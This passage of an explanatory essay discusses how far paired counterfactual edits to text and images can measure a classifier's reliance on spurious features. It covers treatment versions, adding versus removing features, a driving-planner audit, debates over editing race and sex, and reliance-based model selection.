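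The zeros for film reviews don't necessarily show that the classifier ignores praise. The patterns were words such as "excellent" and "stupid", and the rewritten review had to remain as positive or negative as before. If GPT-4o replaced "excellent" with another word of praise, an unchanged score shows only that the classifier doesn't depend on that particular word.

Estimates of confirmed effects can also be too high. When a text contained several of the patterns, the edit normally removed them together, so the change in probability is an upper limit on each pattern's effect. When the researchers removed the patterns one at a time from toxic comments, 9 of the 10 patterns still passed on BERT.

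GIFT, the framework of Zablocki and colleagues, does something similar for images. All six signs of age in its CelebA comparison passed the screen for association, but editing had a net effect of more than 5% for only three of them and more than 10% for only one. GIFT sets no threshold for confirmation, so the number of confirmed signs depends on the threshold the auditor chooses.

A low effect is also harder to interpret for images than for text, because it is harder to confirm that the edit worked. A program can verify that the word "never" is gone from a sentence, but there is no equally exact test for whether an editor has removed a receding hairline. Before rejecting a feature that passed the screen, an auditor should therefore run the effectiveness check on the edited images, and report failed edits separately from successful edits that left the classifier's prediction unchanged.

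## How far the paired effect deserves to be called a gold standard

Some researchers claim that a paired test gives the true effect of a feature, not just a good estimate of it. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), a study of language models, makes the strongest version of this claim. It treats a model as a deterministic function G. The auditor takes an input x, changes one component to get x′, and runs the model on both. The study attributes the difference G(x) − G(x′) "purely" to the changed component. According to *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning* (2023), switching a feature on and off for one profile answers the counterfactual question "with certainty". Xu and colleagues, who swapped objects in photographs, write that intervention isolates "true, unconfounded effects".

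The paired effect is a gold standard for measuring how a change in pixel values affects the model's output, because the auditor compares an image with an altered copy of itself and observes both outputs. Goyal and colleagues similarly argue that confounding doesn't arise when explaining a single prediction, because the pixels fully determine the output.

Suppose that pasting a sticker onto a photograph lowers the score for "mug" from 0.70 to 0.55. The auditor has observed directly, without statistical estimation, that replacing these pixels lowers this score by 0.15. "The model relies on stickers" is a much broader claim. The formula above treats each feature as a component of the input, but the components of an image are pixels, and no single pixel corresponds to the sticker. So the auditor has to choose a particular sticker and photograph, and the result may depend on both.

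### The version of the feature

Epidemiologists call the first difficulty the problem of multiple versions of a treatment. "Exercise", for example, can mean walking or lifting weights, which may affect health differently. The effect of exercise has a single value only if all versions lead to the same outcome, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to tests of language models. An edit that changes a patient's gender also changes particular words, and the model may respond to the wording.

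They take three remedies from the epidemiologists VanderWeele and Hernán. For a sticker, the auditor could:

- define the feature so narrowly that its versions no longer differ in effect, for example "the word 'taxi' in this typeface, at this size, in this corner"
- try many versions and show that the effect is stable
- report an average over versions, under conditions that make the average meaningful

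A narrow definition makes the result precise but less useful, because few real stickers will match it. If the effect varies, the average is

effect = Σ_k p(k) · E[Y(1, k) − Y(0)]

Here Y(1, k) is the output with version k of the feature, Y(0) is the output without the feature, and p(k) is the share of cases in which version k occurs. The auditor has to choose these shares, and different shares can give different averages.

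Sampling few versions limits the precision of this average, however many photographs the auditor edits. If the auditor samples V versions at random and divides n photographs equally among them, then approximately

standard error = √(s_v² / V + s_d² / n)

where s_v is the spread of the effect between versions and s_d is its spread between photographs edited with the same version. If both spreads are 0.10, four stickers and 200 photographs give a standard error of about 0.05. Using 2,000 photographs would hardly reduce it, but using 25 stickers on the original 200 photographs would reduce it to about 0.02.

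In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) measured how much the design of pasted text matters for vision-language models. They added text to photographs denying that a visible object was there, using four designs that ranged from a bare label to a full sentence on a red banner. The bare label had the weakest effect on most models. For six models, a fifth design changed the answer 1.6 to 2.3 times as often as predicted from one of the first four.

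Mohammad and Younis used the measured effects to predict which pairs of models would swap places in a ranking when the mix of misleading cues changed. Their predictions were more accurate when they averaged over the four designs. On one collection of images, 41% of the predicted swaps occurred when they used a single design and 52% when they averaged over all four. Shuffled predictions were right 16% of the time.

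But an average effect applies only to the kind of feature that was sampled. The handwritten notes in SCAM name a different object from the one pictured. When Mohammad and Younis pasted in words that did the same, the effect had a correlation of 0.76 with the effect of the SCAM notes over 30 models. The effect of text denying an object had a correlation of −0.50 with that of the notes, so it tended to reverse the ranking of the models. "Misleading text" is therefore too broad a description of the feature.

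Even the part of a picture that an edit should leave unchanged can have several versions. *Pearl Causal Hierarchy on Image Data* (2022) gives the example of editing a photograph of a cake to make it a pistachio cake. The rest of the picture should stay "the same", but three reasonable interpretations of that phrase lead to three different pictures.

Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the targeted edit with a harmless one, which serves as a sham edit for text. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The rates are so close that the first is little evidence of a gender effect, but they don't rule one out. Flip rates don't measure direction, so gender swaps could push answers consistently towards certain diagnoses while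 paraphrases change them haphazardly. When Yang and colleagues measured direction in a different task, guessing occupations from biographies, they found a clear gender bias.

### The images the auditor edits

Removing the hospital tag and inserting it had different effects because the edits were made to different images. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) distinguishes between adding a feature and removing it. Adding a feature to images that lack it tests whether it is sufficient to produce a label, and removing it from images that have it tests whether the label depends on it. The two results can differ far more than they did for the tag.

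In a hypothetical dataset, 90% of the pictures with a bird feeder also show a hummingbird, compared with 10% of the pictures without one. A classifier gives "hummingbird" a score of 0.95 if it detects either a hummingbird or a feeder, and 0.05 otherwise. Removing the feeder lowers the score only where there is no hummingbird, so the average drop is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. Adding a feeder to the other pictures raises the score by an average of 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. For a classifier that requires both the bird and the feeder, the average drop from removal is 0.81 and the average rise from addition is 0.09.

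| What the classifier requires | Effect from removing the feeder | Effect from adding a feeder |
|---|---|---|
| A bird or a feeder | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| A bird and a feeder | 0.81 | 0.09 |

An auditor who only removed feeders would conclude that the first classifier hardly uses them, although a feeder alone is enough to make it predict "hummingbird". Ravuru and Srivastava edited only texts that already contained the pattern they were testing. The effects they measured show how much the pattern matters in those texts, but not what would happen if it appeared in others.

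The choice of images also determines how close the scores are to 0 or 1. Suppose a watermark multiplies the odds of the label by ten on every picture, which adds about 2.3 to the logit. A score of 0.50 then rises to 0.91, but a score of 0.99 rises only to 0.999. If the watermark occurs mostly on easy pictures of the right class, removing it will barely change the probability, even though it changes the logit as much as on any other picture.

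Mohammad and Younis found signs of such a limit when they combined several cues in pictures of birds on land and water backgrounds. They compared the loss of accuracy from each combination with the sum of the losses from its separate cues. The combined loss was smaller than the sum by more than 0.1 in 9 of 25 comparisons, and larger by more than 0.1 in 2. Once one cue has made most of the answers wrong, a second can't lower accuracy much further, so testing the second cue only in such pictures would make it look unimportant.

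### Influence doesn't make a feature spurious

A large effect doesn't make a feature spurious, as the swapped birds showed. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well influence alone identifies spurious objects for driving planners, programs that turn camera images into a route for the next few seconds. The test removes one detected object at a time from the planner's internal list and measures how much the route changes. This is a paired comparison, although the pixels stay the same.

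The team wrote a simple planner and 400 synthetic scenes so that they would know which influences were spurious. The planner brakes for vehicles and pedestrians in its way, but the team also deliberately made it brake for mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. The audit flagged every object whose removal changed the route by more than a set amount. It found 92% of the spurious cases, but its precision was only 0.34, so about two thirds of the flagged objects were not spurious. Most of these false positives were vehicles that ought to affect the route.

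Guo and colleagues therefore added a physical test of whether the object could matter to the car:

ρ = c · max(π, τ) · ω

Here c is the detector's confidence, π is the overlap between the car's path and the object's present or predicted position, τ rises as a collision gets closer, and ω gives more weight to road users such as pedestrians. The combined score is essentially the influence multiplied by (1 − ρ), except that the audit sets the score to zero when ρ is 0.6 or more. The table shows the average values for each kind of object, with influence on a scale from 0 to 1.

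| Object | Influence | Physical relevance (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead or cutting in | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Pedestrian | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A typical mailbox scores 0.84 × 0.94 = 0.79, well above the threshold of 0.5, while a typical vehicle scores zero. The combined test reached a precision of 0.95 and still found 89% of the spurious cases. Both kinds of information are necessary, because the physical test alone also flagged trees that the planner ignored, and its precision was only 0.19.

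The 0.95 is probably optimistic for real traffic. The same team designed the scenes and the test, and the spurious objects in these scenes are mostly stationary and off the road, which are the traits the test checks for. The test sometimes flagged a slow, distant vehicle as spurious when it was about to cut in, because the vehicle didn't yet look like a hazard.

Guo and colleagues also audited SparseDrive, a planner trained on real driving data, on 81 frames. Removing a physically relevant object changed the route about 9.5 times as much as removing an irrelevant one. But they report that the most influential irrelevant object in each frame had about as much effect as the average relevant one (0.048 against 0.046). The first figure comes from the largest of dozens of values in each frame, so chance probably inflates it, as it did the largest gaps in SpurLens. A sham removal would show how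 much of the change comes merely from disturbing the planner's list.

Image classifiers rarely have such a convenient external test. For chest X-rays, one could start from the rule that nothing outside the body can show pneumonia. A metal token would then be spurious, but the rule wouldn't settle whether a chest drain is, since the drain is inside the body and is there because of the disease.

### Attributes that can't be changed alone

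The definition of the Causal Concept Effect assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same. Goyal and colleagues note that this assumption can fail, for instance when two concepts exclude each other. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that it fails for sex and race because of what these categories are, which would mean that better editing software couldn't solve the problem.

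Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion as an analogy. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, a relation they call constitutive, so these are not separate effects of being Catholic. A causal diagram that showed them as effects would imply that it makes sense to ask what effect being Catholic has when these practices and beliefs stay fixed. But removing a constitutive part changes the thing itself, just as a water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom is no longer water.

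Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex, using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but women applied more often to competitive departments, and the gap disappeared within departments. A causal analysis treats the choice of department as an effect of sex and tries to separate it from the "direct" effect of sex on admission. They reply that the association of some fields with men is part of the social meaning of sex, so an analysis that separates sex from all such associations doesn't measure the social category that discrimination concerns. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) extends the objection to fairness tests and explanations in machine learning, and concludes that these might require an incoherent theory of social categories such as race.

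Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can describe an individual Catholic who rejects papal infallibility and see how a decision-maker responds, but they dispute that the difference in response is the effect of being Catholic. Likewise, an auditor can observe how a face classifier responds to darker skin, but may not be entitled to call that response the effect of race.

Balakrishnan and colleagues, who made the grids of synthetic faces, claim only the narrower result. Their experiment varies only appearance, since a synthetic face has no gender or race beyond the apparent one. The objection doesn't rule out measuring the effects of skin tone and hair length, which are visible properties that an editor can change separately.

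This answer works well for skin tone, but it limits what a small effect can show. If short hair explains most of the errors on dark-skinned women, as Balakrishnan and colleagues suspect, then skin tone isn't the main cause. But whether the classifier discriminates by race also depends on whether hairstyle is part of what race means socially, and no paired test can determine that. The answer also works less well for perceived gender, because observers judge it from hair, makeup and face shape together.

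*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) responds to the objection differently. When it changes the protected attribute, it also uses a causal model to change the attributes that depend on it. For a face, this could mean changing the hair along with the skin. An auditor could report both the narrow effect and this broader one. But the broader effect depends on the causal model, and the method still treats the other attributes as consequences of the protected one, the assumption that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. These difficulties don't arise for watermarks or metal tokens, which are not part of what makes someone a patient or an animal a horse.

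### How often the feature misleads

Even a feature with a large effect does little damage if it seldom points to the wrong answer. Mohammad and Younis used this idea to choose between vision-language models. They tested 40 models, though most of their comparisons use 18 to 30 of them. The models answered questions such as "is there a keyboard?" about pictures in which the surroundings or some text could suggest the wrong answer.

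To measure reliance on surroundings, they erased an object from a picture, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. Reliance is the error rate on the first question minus the error rate on the second, so any general effect of the editing should largely cancel. They then predicted each model's error on a new collection:

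predicted error = source error + Σ_j R_j · d_j

The source error is the model's error on ordinary questions, R_j is its reliance on cue j, and d_j is the share of new questions on which that cue misleads. A separate detector estimates d_j from the new pictures.

For example, suppose model A has a source error of 5% and a reliance of 0.40, and model B has 11% and 0.10. If no questions mislead, A is better. If 20% mislead, both have a predicted error of 13%. If 80% mislead, A's predicted error is 37% and B's is 19%. The better model depends on the share of misleading questions, so the paired effects alone (0.40 and 0.10) don't show which one to choose.

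The prediction worked well on two of three photo collections. Mohammad and Younis registered their choices of model in advance for new images on which most questions were misleading. On Objects365 and OpenImages combined, the model with the lowest source error was wrong 30.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the model chosen with the formula. On COCO, the two choices had similar error rates (6.6% and 6.4%), although Mohammad and Younis had predicted an improvement.

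Paired effects from edited pictures were a better guide to which models were most vulnerable on COCO than to how many errors they would make there. Nearly all the models answered the misleading COCO questions correctly, and the formula predicted several times too many errors. But reliance measured on the edited pictures ranked 18 models fairly well by how often they reported absent objects in unedited COCO photographs, with a correlation of 0.78.

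Mohammad and Younis also built a benchmark, CueDial, that raises the share of misleading questions from 0 to 50% in ten steps. When pasted text denied a visible object, choosing the model with the most confident answers gave an error rate more than 40 percentage points above the best model's, because misled models often stayed confident. The formula's choice stayed within 3 points of the best model. The formula did less well on the handwritten notes in SCAM, where it chose a model with an error rate of 16.3% although another had 11.5%. The measured reliance was a good guide there, but the models' source error on other pictures didn't predict their errors on SCAM's ordinary pictures.

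### What randomised trials have in common with paired tests

Doctors often call the randomised trial a gold standard, but they don't assume that its result holds for every patient and dose. A trial of one tablet in middle-aged adults can give an excellent estimate of that tablet's effect on people like them, but applying the result to children or to a different dose requires further assumptions. Similarly, a paired test that uses one sticker on one collection of photographs can give an excellent estimate of that sticker's effect on photographs like those, but applying the result to other stickers or other kinds of photographs requires further assumptions.

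A drug trial has one advantage over an edited image pair because its patients usually take the same drug that doctors will later prescribe. An edited photograph often contains only an imitation of the feature, such as a printed word in place of a handwritten one. When it does, the auditor also has to show that the model responds to the imitation as it would to the original.

Trial researchers can adjust a result for a new population if they know what makes the effect vary and how common it is there, and the same calculation works for images. Adding a feeder raises the first bird classifier's output by 0.90 when there is no bird and does not raise it when there is one. In a new collection of pictures without feeders, 30% of them with birds, the predicted average effect is 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63. The prediction could be wrong if the new pictures differ in some other way that matters, such as the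 added feeders appearing further away. An auditor with access to the model and some of the new pictures can check this by editing them and running the test again, whereas a doctor with the same worry might need a new trial, which can take years.
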